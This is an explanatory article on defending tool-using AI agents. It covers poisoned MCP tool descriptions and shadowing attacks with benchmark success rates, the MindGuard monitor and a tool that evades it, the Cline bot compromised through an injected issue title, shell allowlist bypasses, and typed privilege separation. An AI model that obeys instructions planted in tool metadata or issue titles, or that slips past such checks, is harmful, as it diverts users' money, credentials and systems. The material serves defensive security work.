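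Yao and colleagues also estimate what would happen if clients did act on the labels. They paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. If every application asked for approval except where a label marked the tool as read-only or non-destructive, that share would drop to 5.4%. This is a large improvement for a rule based on hints, but users would face many more prompts. Among tools that the extraction software had flagged but that turned out to be harmless, the share of pairs requiring a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

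The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools with reassuring labels. Some of those labels may be defensible, since the models that classified the tools sometimes counted reversible actions as destructive. The study also assumes honest servers, so the figure measures ordinary mislabeling, whereas an attacker can put a reassuring label on every tool.

Many labels reflect little deliberate choice. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools and found no annotations on 58.8% of them. Each server had annotations on either all of its tools or none. In the larger survey reported in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), only 26.0% of tools lacked annotations, but a single publisher supplied much of the data, and 39.9% of all tools had the same combination of the four values. A client cannot distinguish a value filled in by a template from one a developer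 chose deliberately.

Descriptions can also be false without malice. Shi and colleagues call a tool inconsistent if the function it claims differs from the function it performs, or if it has effects that its description doesn't disclose:

(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

Φ stands for functions and Ψ for effects on the environment. For example, a file search tool might have the undisclosed effect of changing the folder's permissions. Shi and colleagues had a language model compare tools' descriptions with their code. They asked it once whether the two agreed and once whether they conflicted, with a further round if the answers clashed. The model judged 9.93% of 19,200 tools inconsistent. Most of these descriptions overclaimed or otherwise misstated what the tool does, which is less dangerous than failing to disclose that it writes data. The causes they list include outdated documentation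 and gradual changes to the code.

### Descriptions that steer the agent

Tool poisoning is prompt injection through a tool's metadata. It works even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool, because the model reads every description before choosing a tool. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes a variant called shadowing, in which one server's description changes how the model fills in a call to another server's tool, for example by replacing an email's recipient. Most of the applications examined in the paper hid the call's arguments by default, so a user would probably not have noticed the new address.

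*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) measured how often such attacks work. Its 1,348 test cases, built on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, each paired a harmless request with a poisoned tool. Some poisoned descriptions were meant to trigger an unrelated call, such as reading a private key, and others were meant to alter the arguments of the call the user wanted. Each test put the poisoned tool in the model's input beside the server's real tools and recorded the call the model proposed. An attack counted as a success only if the model proposed using a legitimate tool for the malicious action.

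Across 20 model settings, 36.5% of attacks succeeded on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%, and every model explicitly refused fewer than 3% of the attacks. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages don't describe current ones, but two findings are likely to last longer. More capable models were often easier to attack, because they followed the planted instructions better. Attacks borrowed from tests of malicious tool results almost never worked in a description, so a model that resists injection through one channel may still be vulnerable through another. The benchmark ends when the model proposes a call, which a decision point could still have blocked.

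*MCPSecBench* (2025) tested a simpler attack with no hidden instruction, using a malicious tool whose name was nearly identical to a real tool's. All three applications tested chose the malicious tool every time.

### MindGuard and decision-level security

A monitor that watches only the calls an agent makes will see a legitimate tool receive a well-formed request. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MINDGUARD*, therefore try to measure what influenced the call. Let T_c be the tool that the model calls, A_c the arguments, and I(S, (T_c, A_c)) a non-negative number for the influence of a source S on that call. The call has decision-level security if, for every malicious tool T_i,

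I(T_i, (T_c, A_c)) ≤ θ

where θ is a threshold fixed in advance. Because nobody knows beforehand which tools are malicious, a second version of the definition has a policy that names the forbidden sources for each call and applies the limit to them. Both versions are weaker than noninterference, since a small influence can still tip a close decision.

MindGuard estimates influence from attention, the weights that a model gives to earlier pieces of text when it produces the next one. It works in four steps:

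1. Divide the input into the user's request, each tool's metadata and each earlier result, and divide the output into the tool's name and its arguments.
2. Discard tokens that attract heavy attention whatever the task.
3. For each source s and output part t, add up the squares of the remaining attention weights to get w(s, t).
4. For each tool s that the model did not call, compute α = w(s, t) / (w(u, t) + w(c, t)), where u is the user's request and c is the tool that the model did call. If α exceeds a threshold τ, flag the call and name s as the culprit.

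In the email example, an unrelated tool's description would have a strong link to the recipient's address, and the user's request a weak one.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested MindGuard on five small open models, two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, using attacks from MCPTox. Their main measure was average precision, which summarizes the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms across all thresholds. It ranged from 94.4% to 99.4% when the harmless calls came from inputs with no poisoned tool, and from 81.6% to 98.1% when a poisoned description was present but had failed to change the harmless calls. Among the attacks it detected, MindGuard identified the right tool 95.5% to 100% of the time. With one model in the harder second setting, lowering the threshold τ from 0.9 to 0.3 increased the share of poisoned calls caught from 91.2% to 100%, but also increased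 the share of harmless calls flagged from 0.9% to 38.9%.

These are good results for a detector, but they don't establish the property in the definition. Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attention is not a strict measure of cause, and their argument that attackers would struggle to keep it low is heuristic. They also prove that a call which passes the check satisfies the policy version of decision-level security, but the proof relies on attention to measure influence, so any errors in that measure carry over. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model over the internet can't use it unless the provider runs it.

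MindGuard also ignores calls to the malicious tool itself, on the assumption that ordinary permission checks will catch them. `refresh_supplier` would get past both defenses. MindGuard would not flag the call because the user's request and the tool's own description legitimately account for it, and the permission check would allow it because the tool is labeled read-only.

A case in the MindGuard study shows how poisoned metadata can also defeat defenses that record where values came from. CaMeL, one such defense, can require that an email's recipient come from the user. But it treats everything its planning model writes into the plan as coming from the user, and that model reads tool descriptions. A poisoned description can therefore put the attacker's address in the plan, and CaMeL would treat it as the user's choice. MindGuard traced the address back to the description.

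### The Cline release

A February 2026 attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent, showed that an issue title could give a stranger extensive access. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that in December 2025 the company set up a bot to sort the issues that users report on GitHub, which hosts its code. The bot ran Anthropic's Claude with permission to execute shell commands, and any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue. A crafted title could therefore make the bot run an attacker's code.

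The bot could read the repository but not change its code. However, it shared a cache of stored files with the process that built nightly releases, and that process held the credentials for publishing Cline. Code planted through the bot could use the cache to reach those credentials. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act on the report until Khan published it on 9 February. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes but then deleted the wrong publishing token and left the exposed one active.

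On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0, which installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines without asking. Developers downloaded the version roughly 4,000 times in the eight or so hours it was available, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Cline found no malicious code in it, so it did much less damage than the same access would have allowed.

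The injected title probably led to the token theft, but this is not certain. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a particular issue with an injection in its title, while SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief obtained the token. The flaw itself is not in dispute. An attacker would have gained very little from writing a malicious title if the bot could only choose labels from a fixed list. Cline has since said that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access.

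### Pinning, signatures and operators' labels

When someone approves a tool, the client can pin the tool's metadata by storing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. If the hash later differs, the client asks for approval again. This stops a server from passing review with a harmless description and then replacing it, which matters because the Model Context Protocol allows a server's list of tools to change.

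The hash has to cover every field that anyone relies on. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (March 2026) disclosed that the product's hash left out annotations, so a server could change a tool's label without triggering a new review. Even a complete hash would not reveal that a remote server had changed its code but kept the same description. Pinning is also useless for issue titles and calendar entries, because each one is new.

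A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key issued this text and that nobody has altered it since. It would help against the impostor in *MCPSecBench*, where the problem is telling which of two similar names belongs to the real publisher. But it doesn't prove that the text is true. If the developer of `refresh_supplier` signs the false read-only label, the client learns who made the false statement, but the tool still changes the supplier file.

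Cline's new release process has a similar limit. Each version now carries a cryptographic record that links it to a specific source commit and build. The record would expose a release published with a stolen token, since no genuine build would match it. But if an attacker corrupted the genuine build through a shared cache, the compromised release would still have an authentic record. Cline also removed the cache from its publishing process, which prevents this attack.

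Registries can also check whether the labels are accurate. Stacklok, which sells software for managing MCP servers, proposes that curated registries compare annotations with source code. OpenAI requires correct annotations from developers who submit apps to ChatGPT and may reject an app whose tool descriptions are unclear. Such reviews should catch many honest mistakes, but they are less reliable when a remote server runs different code after the review or when the reviewer is a language model reading text and code that the attacker wrote.

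The remaining option is for the operator, the organization that runs the agent, to ignore the server's labels and assign its own. A tool's author then has no direct say in whether the tool needs approval, but regains that influence if the operator simply copies the tool's description into a label. The operator can also enforce the label. If `refresh_supplier` connects to the supplier file with a read-only account, it cannot overwrite the bank details, regardless of its annotations. The Model Context Protocol maintainers recommend this general approach, using annotations to inform users and relying on deterministic controls such as sandboxes and network restrictions for guarantees.

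Labeling every tool by hand takes work, but an operator can start with the few that an agent needs and require approval for the rest. Each label must also match the right tool. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, tool names need to be unique only within one server, and two servers may share a name. Listing `search` as safe could therefore lead to approval of a different server's `search`, so each entry needs the tool's exact name and a server identifier assigned by the operator.

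## Normalizing attributes before comparing them

The decision point protects the Norwood payment by comparing the proposed account with the one in the supplier file, but this comparison can go wrong when the two are formatted differently. Invoices usually print international account numbers in groups of four characters, while databases tend to store them without spaces. A program that compares the two strings character by character will report a difference even though the account is the same. The usual solution is to convert both values to a canonical form, a single standard way of writing the same thing, before comparing them. Programmers call this conversion canonicalization or normalization.

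### Two ways a canonical form can fail

Let c(x) be the canonical form of a string x. Ideally, c(x) = c(y) exactly when x and y refer to the same thing. The conversion can fail by leaving one thing with two forms, or by giving two different things the same form. Thaler (2013), in *Issues in Identifier Comparison for Security Purposes*, explains that the harm depends on what a match does:

| Failure | A match allows the action | A match blocks the action |
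|---|---|---|
| One thing keeps two forms | a legitimate action fails | a forbidden action goes through |
| Two things share one form | a forbidden action goes through | a legitimate action fails |

A designer can often reduce false matches only by accepting more missed matches, and vice versa, so a conversion that is safe for an allow rule may be unsafe for a block rule. For example, according to Thaler, the standard methods for comparing web addresses strictly avoid treating different addresses as the same but tolerate some missed matches, which makes them risky in a block list.

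According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, a rule that blocks a particular value of a tool's parameter checks the value exactly as the model wrote it, before any normalization. A rule against starting helper agents on the model `opus` therefore matches that short name but not the model's full identifier.

A comparison can have more than two results. In a draft standard for internationalized web addresses, Masinter suggests that it might return "equivalent", "different" or "equivalence cannot be determined". A fail-closed decision point, which blocks when in doubt, can then apply an allow rule only if the result is "equivalent", and a block rule if the result is either "equivalent" or "equivalence cannot be determined".

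### Five kinds of value

How well normalization works depends on the kind of value. Thaler calls an identifier absolute if software can compare it byte by byte, definite if there is one agreed way to compare it, and indefinite if there isn't. An account number is definite once a system has fixed its format, but a person's name is indefinite.

In a file path, `..` means the parent folder, so `/invoices/2026/../2025` and `/invoices/2025` normally lead to the same place. A program can simplify such a path by editing the text, but the text doesn't show which parts are symbolic links, which redirect to another location. If `/invoices/current` links to `/payroll`, a rule that allows reading under `/invoices` will also expose the payroll unless the program uses the file system to find where the path leads. Links also make the simplification unreliable. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025)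 explains that when a program opens `a/../b`, Unix systems first follow any link at `a`, while Windows goes straight to `b` even if `a` doesn't exist. Claude Code checks both the requested path and the file it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if both match, and a deny rule applies if either does.

Capitalization in a web address's host name doesn't matter, and a final dot usually doesn't either, so `Example.com.` should match `example.com`. Numeric addresses are harder because a loose but standard syntax allows `10.0.1.2` to be written as `10.0.258`. A block rule for `10.0.1.2` that compares text would miss the second form, but converting both to binary addresses solves this. Normalization can also go too far. Thaler reports that Java's URL comparison treats two host names as equal if they resolve to the same numeric address, so an allow rule for one company would also cover an unrelated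 company that shares its server.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains many look-alikes. The Cyrillic а and the Latin a are different characters, so two different strings can both look like "paypal". *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39; Hadley and Pournader, 2026) defines two strings as confusable if their "skeletons" are equal. To compute the skeleton of ordinary left-to-right text, a program splits accented letters into a base letter and an accent, removes invisible characters, replaces each character with a representative of its look-alike group, and splits accented letters again.

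A company can use skeletons to detect that a new supplier's name resembles an existing one, but a skeleton is a bad canonical form for an allow rule. The digit 1 and the lower-case letter l map to the same character, so the supplier codes A1 and Al would be treated as identical. Hadley and Pournader compare skeletons to hashcodes and warn that skeletons can change between versions of Unicode. Skeletons can also conflict with NFKC, a normalization that converts variants such as full-width letters to ordinary ones. The blogger paultendo describes this conflict in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. For example, the old long s (ſ) looks like an f, but NFKC turns it into an s. Even lower-casing depends on the language, since Turkish turns I into a dotless ı.

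An amount of money needs a number, a unit and a currency. The string `1.200` means 1,200 in German notation and 1.2 in English. Many payment services take amounts in the smallest unit of the currency, so 1,200 euros becomes 120000 cents. If the decision point reads 120000 as cents and the payment service reads it as euros, a payment within the limit becomes a hundred times too large. Multiplying by 100 doesn't work for every currency, because the yen has no smaller unit in use and the Kuwaiti dinar has a thousand smaller units. A good canonical form is a whole number of the smallest unit and a currency code. Rounding can then cause errors only when a program converts between currencies or receives too many decimal places. With a limit of 1,200 euros, a check that rounds down to whole euros would allow 1,200.99, so it is safer to reject surplus decimals and round converted amounts up before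 the comparison.

Display names are the weakest identifiers for people and companies, because many systems let the sender choose any name. Email addresses are better but still ambiguous. Each mail provider decides whether capitals matter before the @ sign, and Hadley and Pournader point out that nobody can query a server for its rules. `Mark@` and `mark@` at the same domain may therefore be one mailbox or two. An allow rule can require an exact match, but a block rule can't rely on one. An account number is easier to normalize, by removing spaces and capitalizing letters, but it doesn't show whether the account belongs to Norwood.

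### The order of the steps

Normalization protects a decision only if it happens at the right time. For a tool call, the safe order is:

1. Decode the message into characters, once.
2. Parse the characters into a tool name and separate arguments.
3. Normalize each argument.
4. Validate the results, for example by checking that the currency is on the list and the account number has correct check digits.
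5. Decide by comparing the normalized values with the policy and trusted records.
6. Execute the same parsed object that the decision point approved.

MITRE's *CWE-180* describes the error of validating before normalizing. In its example, a program accepts any path that begins with `/safe_dir/` and only then works out where the path leads. The path `/safe_dir/../` passes the check but leads to the folder above `/safe_dir/`. The corrected program works out where the path leads before checking it. MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice, because the second decoding can produce dangerous characters after the check.

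Even when the steps are in the correct order, the check can fail if two components parse the input differently. Thaler gives the hypothetical case of Foo Corp, whose employees have accounts with an outside service. Foo Corp's software treats everything after a # as part of an account's address, but the service ignores the # and everything after it. An employee named Chuck registers the account `alice#stuff`, and Foo Corp issues him a token for it. The service drops `#stuff` and lets him into Alice's account. Each method of comparison is reasonable alone, but together they give Chuck access that neither organization intended. Step 6 prevents components from parsing the tool call itself differently.

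The third failure, which security researchers call time-of-check to time-of-use, happens when the target changes after the check. A program may confirm that a path contains no dangerous links, and an attacker may add one before the program opens the file. Neil's post introduced a remedy in the Go programming language. The program opens a directory once and then opens files through it, rather than checking a path and later opening it by name. Go refuses any path or link that leads outside the directory, though this protection doesn't cover every platform. In Claude Code, when a tool opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location that passed the check.

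Agents leave more time for such changes because the model has to process one result before it proposes the next call. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) manually reviewed 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks. They found 56 that could be vulnerable because an early call read something that a later call assumed had not changed. Combining pairs of risky calls into single tools reduced the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in a test on the chat application Slack. Their automatic detector found at most 25% of the vulnerable sequences, and all their defenses together reduced the share of runs containing a vulnerability only from 12% to 8%.

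For the Norwood payment, the decision point should look up the account itself when it decides, instead of relying on what the agent read five minutes earlier. It should then send that account number to the payment service. If it sends only the supplier's name and the service looks up the account again, someone could change the record between the two lookups.

### Shell commands

A shell is a program that runs typed commands, and many coding agents have a shell tool whose main argument is the command. That argument is free text, but the decision point can't ignore it the way it ignores the payment's justification, because the text determines what happens. A single line can run several programs, redirect their output into files, and insert values that the shell works out only at run time.

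String matching, the simplest control, checks commands against an allowlist of patterns that may run without approval and a denylist of patterns to block. Anthropic calls patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile". For instance, a pattern meant to limit downloads to GitHub fails to match if an option comes before the address or the address begins with https instead of http. A miss in an allowlist only causes an extra prompt, but a miss in a denylist lets the command run. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) summarizes a test of 1,709 real denylists from GitHub. The researchers used a language model to generate ways around each list, then ran them in a sandbox. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile.

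Allowlists have failed in the more dangerous direction, by approving commands that their authors never meant to allow. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has several such records:

- NVD's *CVE-2025-58370* (2025) covers a parsing flaw in the coding agent Roo Code that let extra commands run alongside approved ones.
- NVD's *CVE-2025-65946* describes a validation error through which Roo Code could automatically run commands that matched none of its allowed prefixes.
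- NVD's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026) describes a parsing error that let untrusted commands skip Claude Code's confirmation prompt. Reliable exploitation required placing untrusted content in the model's input.

Vulners' *CVE-2026-30312* attributes a flaw in the allowlist of another agent, DSAI-Cline, to string-based parsing. In September 2026, GCVE published a similar record for OpenClaw, whose allowlist parser could overlook additional commands. These records show that the same kind of mistake affected several independently developed products, but they don't show how often attackers used the flaws.

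A better method is to parse the command into a syntax tree and check each part. Claude Code splits a compound command at its joining operators. The command runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed, and a deny rule applies if any part matches. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes a similar gate for supercomputers, which checks each simple command against a list of permitted programs. The gate deliberately doesn't use a model as a judge, so an auditor can reproduce each decision from the policy and the command, and an attacker can't persuade a model to allow a command.

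However, parsing doesn't help if the shell then parses the command differently. *ParseGap* (2026) defines a gate that makes the decision δ(s) = rules(parse(s)) for a command s and, on "allow", sends the original string s to the shell, which parses it again. Parse divergence occurs when the gate allows a command because the two parsers disagree about where it ends or which words it contains. The supercomputer gate never edits the command, so it has to match the shell's parsing exactly. Even then, the command's effect can depend on files and settings that are not in the text, because the shell fills in variables and wildcards later.

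A fail-closed gate blocks a command it can't parse or asks a person about it. Claude Code asks for approval instead of treating such a command as read-only, and always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, if the user has blocked reading outside the project's folders, Claude Code prompts the user about a command that the parser can't trace, even if it names no outside path, unless a sandbox already enforces the block. *CARE* (2026), a system that checks agents' shell commands, automatically denies an unparseable command if it also contains a high-risk word, which is a weaker rule because it still depends on a list of words.

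The third option is to replace the shell with narrow tools. For example, `run_tests(suite)` could accept only suites from a fixed list and start the test program directly, with the suite as a separate argument. No shell would interpret the text, much as a parameterized query keeps user input from being interpreted as SQL. The tool's author still has to hard-code the program's options, because some may be dangerous, such as a search program's option to delete what it finds. The main drawback is that developers can't write a tool in advance for everything a coding agent might need.

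Strict controls can also drive users to abandon them. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes writing more than 80 command patterns for Claude Code and spending a week adjusting them. The prompts continued, and the developer replaced the patterns with a broad allowance. This is one person's experience, but it suggests using narrow tools for frequent or risky actions and a sandboxed shell for the rest. Anthropic also recommends sandboxing to limit file and network access regardless of the command's text.

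### Resolving "Norwood"

The user asked the agent to pay Norwood, but the payment service needs an account number. Somebody or something has to resolve the name, meaning find the particular record it refers to. If the model does this from the inbox, the attacker's email can supply the answer. A trusted directory, such as the company's supplier file, can instead return a fixed identifier and the account on record. This choice changes the outcome even if the policy always allows payments of 1,200 euros to suppliers:

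| What the agent supplies | What the decision point does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The account from the email | Checks the account's format and the amount | The attacker receives the money |
| "Norwood" and the account from the email | Looks up Norwood and compares the accounts | It blocks the payment |
| "Norwood" only | Looks up Norwood and adds the account on file | Norwood receives the money |

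The third design is the best because the user's task succeeds despite the attack. The payment tool no longer has an argument for the account, so the email cannot change the account. But the email might still persuade the agent to name a different supplier. The decision point should take the name from the user's authenticated message, or find the supplier through invoice 4471 in the company's accounts. The invoice record helps only if the agent didn't create it from the same email.

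Names can be ambiguous even without an attack, such as when the supplier file contains both Norwood Ltd and Norwood Catering. A fail-closed rule continues only if exactly one record matches the name. If no records or several match, the payment stops and the user has to choose. The agent shouldn't select the most likely record, because the attacker's email could influence that choice. The list shown to the user should come from the supplier file and include details such as the town and the last payment, since Thaler warns that people can't reliably distinguish names by sight. Once the user has chosen, the request contains the supplier's identifier, so the name no longer matters.

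A looser search of the supplier directory can be safer than an exact one. If an attacker registers a new supplier called "Norwood", an exact search for that name returns only the attacker's record, and the payment goes to the attacker. A search that ignores endings such as "Ltd" also finds the real supplier, which makes the result ambiguous and stops the payment. The attacker could use this to delay payments to the real Norwood, but that is less harmful than diverting them.

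The rule will also stop some legitimate changes. If Norwood really has moved to a new bank, the agent can't pay the new account until someone in finance confirms the change and updates the record. They could confirm it by calling the phone number already on file, for example.

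## Type systems for agent actions

Once the payment refers to a supplier on file, the decision point can check most of the Norwood call against the company's records. The justification is still a sentence, which can't be normalized because a reason has no standard form.

Developers usually describe a tool's arguments in JSON Schema. A schema can set a minimum and maximum for a number and list the options for a choice. It can also limit a string's length and require its characters to match a pattern, but it can't restrict what the string means.

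A closed type, such as a boolean, an integer from 1 to 10, or an option from a list, fixes the possible values in advance, so the model can only pick one of them. Many model providers have a feature called structured outputs that can enforce this while the model is writing its answer, by ruling out any token that would break the schema.

### How much a closed type can carry

A field with k possible values carries at most log₂(k) bits of information. That is at most 1 bit for a boolean, 2 bits for a choice among four options, and about 5.7 bits for a choice among 52.

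*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies this formula to tool calls. If a gateway recognizes a set D of declared capabilities, such as reading a file or contacting the network, and treats everything else as "deny", each call can carry at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits past it. With ten capabilities, that is about 3.5 bits per call, and eight calls allow 11⁸ (about 214 million) different sequences, which a computer can check exhaustively. These figures count only the kind of action. The arguments add more bits, and a single string argument can add thousands.

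Several small fields can also carry a message together. Twenty integers from 0 to 255 hold 160 bits, and because computers commonly store each letter as a number in that range, they can spell twenty characters, enough for "approved by finance". A model that received the list might decode it. Even a single integer can encode any text if its size is unlimited. A designer therefore has to limit the size of each number, the length of each list, and how many times a sender can use them.

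In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) rank types by capacity, meaning how much an attacker can express through them. Booleans rank below lists of options, which rank below strings. They suggest that a policy might accept a boolean derived from untrusted text because the text then has only 1 bit of influence. Whether this is safe depends on what the boolean controls, since one bit is enough to approve a payment.

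### The dual-model pattern

Closed types are especially useful when one model passes its findings to another. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, written as ordinary software, runs the tools and passes material between the models.

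If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant works as follows:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The controller stores the text without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller inserts the email's text into a request to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
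5. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the summary on the user's screen.

An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the privileged model, which has the tools. Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the privileged model.

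Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complex and less pleasant to use, and any mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. The solution also leaves the stored values unprotected. For the Norwood payment, the privileged model could ask the quarantined model to find the account number in the email, store it as `$VAR1`, and then pay `$VAR1`. The plan would match the user's request, but the money would go to the attacker. CaMeL addresses this by also recording where each value came from.

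Another drawback of hiding the text is that the privileged model receives only the names of variables, so it can't base a choice on their contents. An agent that fixes software bugs, for example, would have to work without any information from the bug report.

### Type-directed privilege separation

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, turn Willison's exception into a general method. The quarantined model may send the privileged model a "handoff", a set of fields that can hold only these types:

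| Type | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Integer | any whole number |
| Float | any number with a decimal part |
| Boolean | true or false |
| Enumerated option | one item from a list of strings that the developer has vetted |

A handoff can combine several fields into an object or an array. Arrays need a small maximum length so that an attacker can't spell out a message across many values, but the paper gives no general figure. Other text has to stay in variables that the privileged model can't read. The quarantined model may read anything, because it doesn't choose the agent's actions.

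Jacob and colleagues argue that none of the four types can contain an instruction. Their argument is convincing for booleans and vetted options. For numbers, it depends on limits that the method doesn't require, although a developer can easily add them.

They tested the method on three agents that need untrusted content to decide what to do.

The shopping agent searches WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products, for an item that matches the user's request. WebShop has no reviews, so the researchers generated some with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attack hides an instruction in one review to drive the agent away from the product it should buy. In the defended version, the quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers from 0 to 10, rating how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model gets the median of each score and the number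 of reviews. If a product has many reviews, a single malicious one can't move the median far.

The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email with another person, played by a second agent. In the attack, that person asks for the contents of the user's calendar. The defended version reduces the email thread to a list of suggested time slots and keeps the meeting description in a variable. The privileged model compares the slots with the calendar, then either books the meeting or proposes other times. A separate model, isolated from the quarantined one, writes the reply. The other person can still learn from the replies when the user is free, but cannot request appointment details through a list of time slots.

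The bug-fixing agent starts with a bug report, which may come from anyone with an account on the code-hosting site. Its defense has more stages:

1. The quarantined model investigates the report in a copy of the code. It returns one of 52 bug categories, one of three levels of difficulty, and a list of suspicious regions in the code. Each region consists of a file number, a first line, a last line and one of eight roles.
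2. Ordinary software converts the file numbers into file paths, using a list that it made before the run.
3. A planner model, which sees this handoff but not the report, writes three plans for a fix.
4. A judge model, which does see the report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
5. The privileged model receives the handoff and the chosen plan, and fixes the bug in a clean copy of the code.

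The researchers tested this agent on 180 real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a coding benchmark. The attack told the agent to create an unrelated file. They measured task completion without attacks:

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
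| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros are expected from the design. The calendar and bug-fixing attacks relied on requests that no handoff can express, and taking the median limited the effect of the one hostile review. Each case study used a single fixed attack text, and no attacker used knowledge of the handoff's fields to try to fill them with harmful values.

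The agent's performance drops more when the conversion to typed values loses information the task needs. Reviews reduce fairly well to scores, and emails about meetings to time slots. But a bug report often explains what the program should have done, which a category and some line numbers can't convey, and the defended agent fixed about a third fewer bugs than the undefended one. Jacob and colleagues also had to test many versions of the bug-fixing handoff before they found a good one.

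The same handoff shows why the limit on arrays matters. In a repository with 2,048 files of up to 1,024 lines each, one region carries about 34 bits, so a list of ten could encode more than forty characters. File paths are also a risk, because the privileged model sees them as text. Outsiders who can add files to the repository can choose names that contain instructions, even though the quarantined model returns only a number.

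### Typed policies in Cedar

The decision point can use types as well. Cedar, the policy language in AWS's gateway, lets developers declare a schema for requests. The paper *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an application for sharing to-do lists. Its schema declares the kinds of entity, such as users, teams and lists, and their attributes. For instance, every list must have an owner who is a user. The schema also states which principals (Cedar's word for subjects) and resources each action applies to, and can specify the types of the values in the context.

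Before deployment, a validator checks every policy against each combination of types that the schema allows. It catches policies that misspell `resource.owner`, apply a numeric comparison to two users, or read an optional attribute without first checking that it exists. It also warns about policies whose conditions are always true or always false.

*How We Built Cedar* (2024) states that evaluating policies can't cause a type error if the validator accepts the policies and the request conforms to the schema. However, validation is optional according to the Cedar documentation, so an operator can run policies that would fail it.

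AWS generates the schema for its gateway from the tools' MCP descriptions, so if a tool declares its justification as a string, the schema will presumably accept any string there. The gateway also uses Cedar to work out which tools the policies would always block, and leaves them off the list it sends the agent. As a side effect, poisoned descriptions of those tools can't influence the model.

Cedar supports very few operations on strings. In the 2024 version of the language, a policy can test whether a string equals another value, belongs to a set, or matches a simple pattern using the `like` operator. The pattern is part of the policy, so a request can't supply its own. A policy can't join strings, extract parts of them, or match regular expressions.

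Cutler and colleagues keep Cedar small because more expressive languages can be slow, hard to prove safe and impossible to analyze precisely. Cedar can translate any valid policy into a logical formula that a solver can always decide, so administrators can find out exactly what a change would do. In one of AWS's examples, a policy denies bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and a developer adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The condition makes the policy more permissive, though it looks stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items, for example, now gets the discount. The analysis shows this before the new policy takes effect.

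None of these checks tests whether a string is true, so the validator would accept a rule that searches the justification for "approved by finance". If the schema omitted the justification, the validator would reject the rule.

### Checking a program before it runs

A Cedar policy applies to one call at a time, but some rules concern how several steps combine. In several research systems from 2026, the agent writes a short program instead of proposing separate calls. Before the program runs, a compiler checks its effects, meaning its interactions with the outside world, such as writing a file. In Haskell, a function's type shows which effects it can have, so the compiler can reject a program that includes a forbidden effect.

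Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, present a Haskell system called ELBA. Their main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies and may write only entries that come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. It works like this:

1. The developer writes a library with three functions, which search DBLP, fetch an entry and append an entry to a file. The fetching function returns a value of type `Trusted Bib`, and the appending function accepts no other type. Code outside the library can't create such a value from a string.
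2. The developer defines an effect type, `BibIO`, that permits only these three functions. Haskell's standard function for writing files has another effect type, `IO`.
3. The application sends the model the user's request, the available functions and the type that the program must have, `BibIO ()`.
4. The model writes a program, which might search for papers on a subject, find the earliest and append it to the file.
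5. The type checker examines the program. If the model has made up an entry, the program contains a string where it needs a `Trusted Bib`. If the model has called the standard file-writing function, the program has the wrong effect type. ELBA returns the error to the model, which tries again.
6. ELBA runs the program once it passes.

When the model needs to see a result before it can plan the next step, it can write a program that calls the agent again with that result. The compiler checks the new program against the same effect type, so a nested agent can't gain permissions that its parent lacks. ELBA can also exclude the Haskell features that would let code bypass the type system.

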